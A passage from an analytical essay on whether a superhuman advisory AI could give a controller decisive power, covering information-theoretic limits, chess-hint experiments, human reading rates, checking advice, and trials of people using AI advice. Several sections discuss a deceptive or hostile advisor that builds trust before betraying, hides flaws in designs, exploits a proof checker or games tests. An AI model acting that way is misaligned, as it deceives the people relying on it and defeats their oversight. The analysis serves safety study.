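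Kelly proved that at fair odds the best growth rate equals the information received. *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (Barron and Cover, 1988) extended this to investment markets in general, where side information raises the best growth rate by at most the information received. Each bit at most doubles the investor's wealth and may add nothing. In one of the paper's examples, one stock always returns the stake and another loses either a quarter or a half of it, with equal probability. Learning which loss is coming takes one bit, but nobody should buy the second stock either way.

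An advisor may also know more than it can send. In *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, Erkip and Cover (1998) studied an informant who knows something relevant but can send the investor only R bits per round. The investor gains at most R doublings per round, and each further bit adds less than the one before. In bets like Kelly's, the initial gain per bit is the square of the correlation between what the informant knows and what happens. If the informant is right 90 percent of the time, the correlation is 0.8, so the gain starts at 0.64 doublings per bit and averages 0.53 over a whole bit. With a correlation of 0.5, it starts at only 0.25 doublings per bit.

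Fifty-two weekly tips at 90 percent reliability carry about 28 bits, and would typically turn $1,000 into about $200 billion for Kelly's gambler. This can't happen in practice, because the theorem assumes that the gambler can reinvest his profits and choose how much to stake. Kelly also describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. The same 52 tips would earn him about $42 on average. The value of the 28 bits therefore depends almost entirely on what the recipient can do with them.

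The theorem also assumes that the gambler's stakes don't move the odds. Kelly points out that if an outcome pays too well, the extra betting on it lowers the payout, and he suspects that the same thing happens in stock markets. Nobody would take the other side of an even $100 billion bet on a baseball game. Well before the gambler had that much money, other people would have noticed the winning streak and ended the doublings by refusing the bets or copying them. A military rival can do more than a bookmaker, because it can change the event itself. If a general always attacks where the line is weakest, the enemy will start moving troops to wherever an attack seems likely.

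A short answer can be worth more than its length suggests if the controller's probabilities were wrong. The limit of one doubling per bit applies to someone whose probabilities were already right. Barron and Cover treat mistaken probabilities separately, and the growth an investor loses to them has no fixed ceiling. Suppose everyone gives an event a one-in-1,000 chance, and a bet on it pays 1,000 times the stake. If the advisor correctly reports that the event will happen, a controller who stakes everything multiplies the money a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings from a single yes. If such events happen once in 1,000 times, an average answer carries only about 0.01 bits, and the limit holds. But if experts are often confidently wrong, such answers come up often, and each is worth many doublings. A superhuman advisor seems most likely to be valuable in this way, provided the controller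 believes it over the experts.

### A few engine moves in a chess game

Sparing use of a computer to cheat at chess gives a rough measure of how much a little superhuman advice is worth. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had the chess program Stockfish play against itself at an Elo rating of 1500, the level of a human player past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, rated 3190 and stronger than the world champion, followed each game and could replace a limited number of White's moves. Keren counted a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged each result over a million games.

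Without help, White scored 0.515. One hint raised this to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. The rule for timing these hints compared the gain from a hint now with the expected gain from waiting. A simpler rule gave a hint whenever it improved White's prospects by more than a set amount. Under that rule, White scored 0.66 with one hint, 0.76 with two, 0.84 with three and 0.91 with four. Each hint added less than the last, the same pattern as in Erkip and Cover's theorem.

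A single well-timed hint was worth about 140 Elo points. A typical position has around 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits, and the choice of moment adds a few more. That is a large gain from so little information, but 140 points is only about a twelfth of the gap between the weak player and the strong one. Keren also tested only evenly matched opponents, against whom one good move can easily change the result. Four hints would probably not keep a 1500 player from losing to a grandmaster.

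Goldowsky, in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, reports a similar estimate for even less information. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand said one yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 points. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who detects cheats for the chess authorities, called the estimate reliable. The close agreement is partly luck, since Anand was estimating and Keren was measuring programs. Keren expects people to gain less than programs, because they are worse at turning a good position into a win, and estimates that a person with one hint would score about 0.63, a gain of roughly 85 points.

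Timing mattered more than the number of hints. When Keren placed hints at random, one made no difference and five raised the score only to 0.585, well below the score with a single well-timed hint. Keren's helper looked at every position and decided when to step in. An oracle that speaks only when asked can't do this, so its controller has to recognise the critical moment. A strong player often can, which is why Anand's single answer could be worth so much. The strong player has already found the sacrifice and only needs to know whether it works, whereas a weak player wouldn't have thought of it. The same advisor is therefore worth more to a controller with good generals and engineers, who know what they are unsure about, although people often fail to use even good advice.

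Very narrow channels are also easy to hide. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, officials caught a scheme in which a helper at home texted computer moves to a colleague in the playing hall, who signaled them to the player by where he stood. Regan says his usual methods almost never catch a single computer-supplied move.

### Steering a situation that keeps changing

A chess hint is useful only if the helper has seen the current position. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on control that resembles Kelly's limit on betting. They measure uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits. Controllers who act without observing the system can reduce this uncertainty only up to some maximum. Each bit of information they gather by observing it first raises that maximum by at most one bit.

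In the simplest case, a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a person can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the person can't make the final position any more certain. Looking supplies one bit, which is just enough to get the switch into the up position every time. In a chaotic system, the uncertainty grows by itself. If it doubles with every step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step just to stop it growing.

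For an advisory AI, this limit applies first to the reports it receives. However clever the advisor is, a plan based on last week's positions can guide the army only as well as that information allows. The required rates can be modest, though. If uncertainty about a negotiation doubles every day, the minimum is one bit a day. Ten thousand military units that each need one bit a minute would together require about 170 bits a second.

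Force can sometimes replace information. Touchette and Lloyd note that their switch would need no observation if an action could push both positions into the same state, as a spring does when it closes a door from any position. A controller who could disarm every rival at once wouldn't need to know which of them was planning an attack. Touchette and Lloyd also say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, so a controller who has gathered enough bits may still fail. Their follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that learn and systems with many interacting parts to future work. A society of rivals is such a system, so the theorem gives a minimum amount of information for controlling it but doesn't show that the minimum is enough.

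### How fast people can take advice in

The advice goes to a human being, and people process information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of a century and found that people act on about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. People take in information hardly any faster. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, which is 18 bits a second. In the game Twenty Questions, a player thinks of one thing out of perhaps a million within a few seconds, which is again 10 bits a second or less.

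Speech seems faster in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, where Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that people speaking any of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, and languages with less informative syllables are spoken faster. Zheng and Meister put listening at only about 13 bits a second, partly because they assume a slower speaker and partly because their figure of one bit per character allows for how predictable a whole passage is.

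A better connection to the brain would not obviously help. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, this includes the choice of key but not how hard the typist presses it. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that a brain implant with a huge number of electrodes might eventually convey typed language about as fast as a phone call.

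These rates are still high enough for a great deal of advice. A person who works 2,000 hours a year has 7.2 million seconds, and at 10 bits a second could take in 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, which is about 14 million words. A staff of 1,000 could take in 72 billion bits a year, or about 280 billion at the rate that Coupé and colleagues measured. Taking in the 170 bits a second for the 10,000 military units would require at least 17 officers who did nothing else.

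The total for the staff is misleading if one person has to make the decision, because the 1,000 people can pass on what they have learned only through the same slow channel. A ruler who spends an hour a day on the AI's advice, 250 days a year, can take in 9 million bits a year. If each decision comes with a 500-word explanation, or about 2,500 bits, the ruler could read the case for 3,600 decisions a year, about 14 a day, and few rulers make that many important decisions.

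However, people read faster than they understand. Zheng and Meister's tasks all have a clear criterion for success, such as the right card or the right key, and people practise them for years. A mathematician may read a ten-page proof in half an hour but need a month to see why it works. If the controller insists on understanding every step, the rate could be hundreds of times lower than calculated here, and the channel would be an obstacle.

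### Designs, and questions nobody thinks to ask

Twenty bits can pick one plan out of a million only if the controller and the advisor share a numbered list. Without one, the advisor has to describe the plan. This takes more bits, but a page of text carries only about 2,500 and takes about four minutes to read. The controller doesn't need to see the 999,999 rejected plans, and the advisor can invent plans that no human would have put on a list.

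Designs vary much more in length. It takes about 1,300 bits, less than a page of prose, to specify a protein drug of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds. A one-gigabyte file describing every part of a complex machine holds 8 billion bits, and one person reading at 10 bits a second would take 111 working years to finish it. A staff of 1,000 could split the file and finish in about six weeks, but each person would know only a thousandth of the machine.

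Nobody has to read such a file, since a computer can copy it in seconds and a factory's machines can follow it. The humans need only the few bits that tell them to build the thing and how to use it. Such a file still counts as advice, like the weapon blueprint, and it makes the amount of information almost irrelevant to premise 2. However, it also gives a dishonest advisor a lot of room to hide things.

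The advice is still limited by the question the controller asks, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. Early estimates were that a bomb would need tonnes of ordinary uranium, far too much for any aircraft to carry. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, asked instead how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 it would take, and estimated about a kilogram. The figure was much too low, but it helped to persuade the British government to start a bomb project. An oracle asked only about ordinary uranium could have answered accurately without helping anyone build a bomb. A controller can reduce this problem by asking, "What should I be asking?", which takes very few bits but lets the advisor set the agenda.

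### An oracle that only reports whether a proof exists

A controller would find it hardest to gain a decisive advantage from a system that accepts only one kind of question. Arbital's set-theory oracle is one example, and nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

At one question a second, this oracle could supply a tenth of the information a person can take in, so the number of bits isn't what makes it weak. Bostrom's method of extracting a genie's program digit by digit through yes-or-no questions fails here because nobody can state "the next digit of a working genie's code is zero" as a theorem, which would require a mathematical definition of a working genie.

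Where people can state the question exactly, the oracle is more useful than Arbital's entry suggests. A reader commented there that "oracle" in computer science already means a black box that instantly solves one kind of decision problem. Computer scientists know how to get long answers out of such boxes. For example, much of the world's encryption has relied on the fact that it is hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number. A controller could ask whether it is provable that the number has a prime factor below some value, then halve the range and ask again. The smaller factor of a 2,048-bit number has at most 1,024 bits, so about 1,000 answers would reveal it, in roughly 17 minutes at one answer per second. This would work only if the system were extraordinarily good at factoring, since it would have to establish that such a factor existed before reporting a proof.

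Reading other people's secrets would give the controller a considerable advantage, but one far short of domination, and rivals could change their codes. The same method could in principle answer many engineering questions, such as whether any wing under a certain weight can bear a certain load, because these become mathematical problems once the controller's engineers write down the equations. The answers would be only as good as those equations. Nobody has equations for what a rival government will do.

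## Whether the controller can check advice, and when to follow it unchecked

Premise 3 requires that the controller can tell good advice from bad. A controller who can't might reject an excellent plan or be harmed by following a bad one. Machines can check some answers, such as proofs. People can check others by trial, such as an engine design, by building the engine and running it. A strategy is harder to check because people can judge it only after following it, and sometimes they can't judge it even then.

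### Proofs, trials and hindsight

Mathematics is again the best case. Lean's checker gives the same result for a proof whether the advisor who submitted it is honest or lying, so the controller has to trust the checker but not the advisor. Human readers are less reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

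A proof can pass Lean's check even if its theorem isn't the one that matters. Every line of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but it concerns a fluid under an outside force, so it doesn't settle what happens without one. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. An advisor that is very good at finding software flaws might also find one in the checker and use it to get a false proof accepted. Running the proof through a second checker, written by other people, makes this harder.

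Little of what a would-be ruler wants from an AI comes with a proof, but most of it is designs, which people can test without understanding. For example, Barak and Edelman note that engineers can test a bridge's stability before anyone builds it. They add that an AI trained to pass such tests may exploit the differences between the test and actual use. Human engineers have done this too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

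Trials also miss rare failures. A weapon that fails one time in 100 has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. Some trials are too dangerous to run. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues had to settle the question by calculation. Trials can also give a secret away. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb within days of its explosion.

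A controller can't check strategic advice, such as whether to threaten a rival now or wait a year, by trying both options and comparing the results. Hindsight may not settle the question either. People still disagree about whether the American nuclear monopoly was decisive, more than 75 years after it ended.

A bid for dominance would need both designs and strategy, but the better the designs, the less it would depend on strategy. If engineers could build Bostrom's button, which would harmlessly disarm every other country, they could test much of the machinery, and the controller would need little strategy beyond pressing it. With anything weaker, the outcome depends on how rivals respond, which engineers can't test in a laboratory. For example, the United States could test its plutonium bomb in New Mexico, but not how Stalin would respond to a threat.

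### How well experts judge research proposals

Research proposals fall between designs and strategies, because people can carry them out but may need months to learn whether the idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge such proposals in AI safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal.

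At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the text. After the revisions, overall agreement was no higher, at 49 percent, but it was 68 percent for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

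For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the confident researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, and most other models did about as well as chance. A controller who asked a second AI to judge the first one's proposals would therefore have gained little.

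These percentages measure only how often the experts agreed. Nobody carried out the proposals, so experts who agreed may all have been wrong. All the proposals came from one model, and many may have been about equally good, which would have made agreement harder. The experts might have agreed about a brilliant proposal. But a ruler with a superhuman advisor would also be choosing among plans that all look competent, and experts who can't agree about a few months of research are unlikely to agree about a ten-year plan for ruling the world.

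### An advisor that explains and a chief executive that doesn't

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI for big decisions. An "AI advisor" simulates the effects of a decision, may suggest a course of action, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. Human managers then decide and judge the results. An "AI CEO" picks a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it. They liken this to a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The only full justification for such a strategy is an enormous tree of moves, so the managers must follow it blindly.

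Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would give an AI such trust, given how much people argue about whether human chief executives are any good. They also doubt that the strategies would justify it, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans to work. They expect that an AI could often explain its strategies, since checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

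One reader objected that an AI would need to find only one unexplainable strategy that worked, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. The logic is fair, but the controller would still have to tell that strategy from the many that only sounded clever.

A more serious problem is that a convincing explanation can be false. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges questioned a single consultant who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The judges were less accurate when the consultants were skilled humans than when they were weak AI systems. When two debaters argued opposing sides, judges were more accurate with skilled humans than with the AI systems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

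The experiments may overstate the danger. Consultants had to defend whichever answer the experimenters assigned, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is. An advisor who picks its own answer will often pick the right one. Debate also helped less in mathematics, coding and logic than when judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see. A ruler asking about a rival's intentions is more like a judge who can't see the text.

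### When the advisor wants something slightly different

An advisor that can't prove its answers may still be worth listening to if its goals are close to the controller's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such an advisor can credibly report.

Suppose a controller must decide what share of a budget to spend on computers. The best share for the controller, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the advisor knows it. If the controller spends a share a, its loss is (a − θ)². The best share for the advisor is θ + b, where b is its bias, and its loss is (a − θ − b)². With b = 0.05, the advisor's best share is always five percentage points higher than the controller's.

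If the controller believed exact figures, the advisor would add five points to each of them. The controller would learn to subtract five, the advisor would start adding ten, and so on, so the advisor can't credibly report exact figures. Sobel and Crawford proved that the advisor will in effect report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. When the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must be indifferent between the two reports. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) uses this condition to show that each interval is 4b wider than the one below it, where b is the advisor's bias (five points in this example).

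The number of possible messages follows. If the lowest of N intervals has width w, together they have width

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the advisor can use at most three. These mean "below 13 percent", "between 13 and 47 percent" and "above 47 percent", and the controller responds by spending 7, 30 or 73 percent.

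The controller's expected loss from listening is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

which is 0.0159 here. A controller who ignores the advisor does best by spending half the budget and expects to lose 1/12, or 0.0833. One who lets the advisor decide loses b², or 0.0025, because the share is always exactly five points too high. As typical errors, these losses correspond to about 13 points for listening, 29 for ignoring the advisor and 5 for delegating.

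| Bias b | Most messages possible | Expected loss from listening | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

If the advisor has only one possible message, its reports are worthless. In this example, delegating the decision to the advisor is better than listening to it whenever it can report anything useful, and better than guessing until the bias reaches about 0.29. A small conflict of aims also limits how much the advisor can convey, and better screens can't fix that. Three possible messages carry less than 1.6 bits, however long the advisor talks.

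*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed more generally that a principal should delegate a decision to an advisor rather than consult it, unless their interests conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. Consulting does badly because the controller second-guesses every report and the advisor distorts its reports in anticipation. If the controller gives up the decision, the advisor has no reason to distort anything. The gap between the advisor's knowledge and the controller's would presumably be larger with a superhuman advisor than with any human expert, which strengthens the case for delegating to it.

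Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for the controller of an advisory AI, who always has a veto because people carry out every action. To delegate properly, the controller would have to order the staff to follow the advice and then resist interfering.

Some decisions are yes or no, unlike setting a budget. When the principal has no information about such a decision, *Accept or Reject* finds that consulting the advisor and delegating to it lead to the same outcome. The advisor recommends going ahead whenever it would do so itself. Some of those cases are bad for the principal, and a larger bias adds more of them, but enough are good that the principal does best to accept. A ruler who has no information and asks only "Should we attack?" therefore gains nothing by keeping the decision.

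An advisor is also more likely to report honestly when the options are far apart. Suppose the best share can only be 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, all equally likely. An advisor that wants five points more than the best share will report the truth, because exaggerating would overshoot the share it wants by at least 20 points. It will stay honest unless its bias exceeds half the gap between options, or 12.5 points.

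The argument for delegation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the controller asks only one question, so the advisor has no reputation to protect and no later chance to exploit the controller's trust. It also assumes that the controller knows the size of the advisor's bias. Suppose instead that the advisor might be an enemy that would pick the worst possible share. Delegating to such an enemy would cause an average loss of 0.58, so the controller would do better to ignore the advisor and spend half the budget if the chance of hostility were above about 14 percent. Nobody can yet measure an AI's aims well enough to determine the size of its bias or the chance that it is hostile.

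The model also assumes that the controller can't check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of "cheap talk" with models in which an advisor can withhold information but can't lie. In the budget example, suppose that the advisor could prove the right share. If it were 100 percent, the advisor would prove it. Silence would then mean that the share was lower, so an advisor that knew it was 99 percent would prove that, and the same reasoning applies to each lower share. The controller would learn the exact figure without delegating. But this works only if the controller knows that the advisor has a proof, because an advisor that keeps quiet about a flaw in its controller's defences looks the same as one that hasn't found any.

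### When the advisor might be an enemy

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study when to trust an oracle. A player receives advice from an oracle far stronger than either player. The oracle may be trying to make the player win or lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The paper suggests training both types of oracle with machine learning, then finding how likely it must be that the oracle is friendly before the player should follow its advice. A threshold above 40 percent would be worse news for advisory AI than a threshold of 20 percent.

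A player who can't judge the advice at all should sometimes follow it anyway. Miller and colleagues imagine N doors with a prize behind one of them. A friendly oracle names the right door and a hostile one names a wrong door. A player who follows the oracle wins only if it is friendly, and a player who guesses wins with probability 1/N, so the player should follow the oracle if the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With a million doors, the player should follow even an oracle that is almost certainly hostile, as long as the chance that it is friendly is more than one in a million. The same reasoning applies to a chess player in a nearly hopeless position.

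This works because opening a wrong door does no harm. If following friendly advice gains G, following hostile advice loses L, and ignoring the oracle gains nothing, then following its advice unchecked is worthwhile only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, where p is the chance that the oracle is friendly. If a failed attack would be ten times as bad as a successful one would be good, p has to exceed about 91 percent. A ruler who is already losing a war has less to lose and could reasonably accept much worse odds, so desperate rulers are the ones most likely to obey an advisor they don't trust.

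Miller and colleagues show when a record of good advice is a reason to trust an advisor. In this version of their game, the player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle gives advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the oracle leads the player to the great prize first, the player can trust its second suggestion, because a hostile oracle would never let the player have the great prize just to deny them the small one. Suppose another door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would then give up the great prize to set off the trap, so good advice on the first door doesn't show that the oracle can be trusted. Advice about seizing power is more like the version with the trap, because a hostile advisor would be willing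 to provide years of excellent weapon designs if the controller then followed its advice into one disastrous war.

*Deception Chess* describes a small human version of the experiment from 2023. The player, Alex, was rated about 800 to 900, and three advisors rated around 1500 to 1600 helped him against a computer program of intermediate strength. One advisor was honest and the other two wanted him to lose, but Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisors, avoided positions that looked risky, and found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of one. However, he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the dishonest advisors was the honest one.

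That advisor had planned to build trust first and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. At one point he invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to steer Alex away from the move all the advisors thought was best. The worry turned out to be correct and saved Alex from a serious mistake, which is an error a superhuman liar wouldn't make. In a second game, a beginner with advisors rated about 1900 lost after following a liar's advice under time pressure. Two games are very weak evidence, but they suggest that judging moves protects a player better than judging the advisors' characters, and that judging moves gets harder as the gap in skill widens.

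*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested more people on simpler questions about physics, logic, probability and facts. A chatbot argued for an answer in each of five conversations, and the experimenters controlled how often it was right in the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the consistently right one 38 percent. The questions were hard enough that participants had little other basis for judging the chatbot's answers. A controller who can test designs gets this kind of feedback, while one who relies on long-term strategy may wait years for it.

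### Whether a checkable answer can be powerful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't check any output of a superhuman AI that is powerful enough to change the course of the world, so checking can't make such advice safe. In his view, a plan that powerful would have to use facts people don't know, since otherwise they could have made it themselves. Without those facts, they can't trace the plan's consequences through a complicated world. They could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He compares the problem to showing someone in the thirteenth century a complete and accurate design for an air conditioner, which wouldn't let them see why the air comes out cold.

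Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every area of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* counters that this intuition comes from studying NP, roughly the class of mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. People who think about these problems all day mostly see cases where checking is easy. This explains why computer scientists might be biased, but Christiano appealed to practical engineering, where verification often is easier. However, most engineers are trying to make something that works, so his evidence tells us less about designs from an advisor that is trying to hide a flaw.

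The air conditioner example suggests how far each of them is right. People in the thirteenth century could have switched it on and felt the cold air, so they could have checked that it worked without understanding why, but they could not have checked everything else it did. In the 1930s manufacturers began replacing the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which passed the safety tests of the time. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, but Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases would destroy the ozone layer.

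Yudkowsky was writing about how to save the world safely, which requires knowing all the important consequences. Someone who wants to dominate the world may care only whether the weapon works, and can test that. His argument is therefore weaker against Bostrom's remark than against the plans he had in mind, as long as the advisor is honest. It still mostly holds if the advisor is dishonest, because the harm would come from something the controller didn't think to test.

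Christiano also rejects the idea that everything must depend on one world-changing act. A controller could likewise ask for a thousand modest improvements to weapons, codes and factories and check each one, instead of having to trust a grand plan. That would satisfy premise 3 about as well as anything could. But building and testing a thousand improvements takes time, which rivals can also use.

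## How well people use AI advice in experiments

Even if an answer fits through the advice channel and someone could check it, people may still use it badly. Experiments can measure the whole channel at once by giving some people an AI's advice, withholding it from others and comparing the results. If researchers also test the AI alone, they can see how much of its ability is lost when it works through people.

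The relevant comparison depends on the controller's rivals. If they have no comparable AI, the controller's staff only need to do better with advice than without it. If a rival has a similar AI and lets it act alone, the staff need to do about as well as the AI itself.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

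Most of those AIs were of older kinds, so these figures are out of date. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The update drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

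AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and people checked little of their work. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which often means the true average gain is lower than the reported one. But the two analyses share almost no studies and reach the same result, so the pattern is probably real.

In the earlier analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks and found that people alone identified birds in pictures with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that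 people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

A superhuman advisor would always outperform its controller's staff, so on this evidence they would usually make its answers worse. The staff would still do much better with the advisor than without it. In the earlier analysis, people gained more from AI when it outperformed them.

### Doctors with a chatbot

Medicine has some of the best trials with expert users. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it had 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

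In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) then tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors used the model. They took the cases and scoring system from Goh's trial and customised GPT-4 to work as a partner. Doctors pasted in the whole case, and the AI gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and pointed out any disagreements. The 70 doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, against 75 percent with ordinary reference sources.

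*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 skin doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone and could revise each answer after seeing one from an AI that cited medical texts. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one did worse with the AI than without it. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right 87.5 percent of the time.

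The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between people alone and AI alone the doctors covered.

| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh's trial | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
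| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The improvement from Goh's trial to the next one is the best evidence that the interface matters, because both trials used the same cases and versions of GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors in the next trial were different people and had a demonstration first. The paper's abstract also gives the AI's score as 90 percent, not 87, which would lower the shares of the gap closed to 47 and 67 percent. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first could also copy it, which may partly explain their high score.

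In the other group, the AI seemed to copy the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering those answers, but it appears from the transcripts that it took them into account anyway. A controller who tells an advisor what the staff already think may therefore get a less independent opinion.

Other trials of doctors give mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI read chest X-rays better than 78 percent of them. Its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. They did best when the AI was confident and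 they were not.

The skin doctors sometimes rejected correct advice and sometimes gave up correct answers of their own. They switched to the AI's answer in 64 percent of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 65 percent of the cases where only they were right. If they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it, they would have scored 94 percent, well above the AI alone.

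Citations made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. Doctors who thought a citation supported the AI's correct answer adopted it 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. But when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These samples are small, but they give a controller reason to doubt that good references will expose bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a similar result from another trial, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

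### Novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two trials in 2025 gave people with little biology experience the best models of the time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

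Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken without AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and only ten novices did all the written tests.

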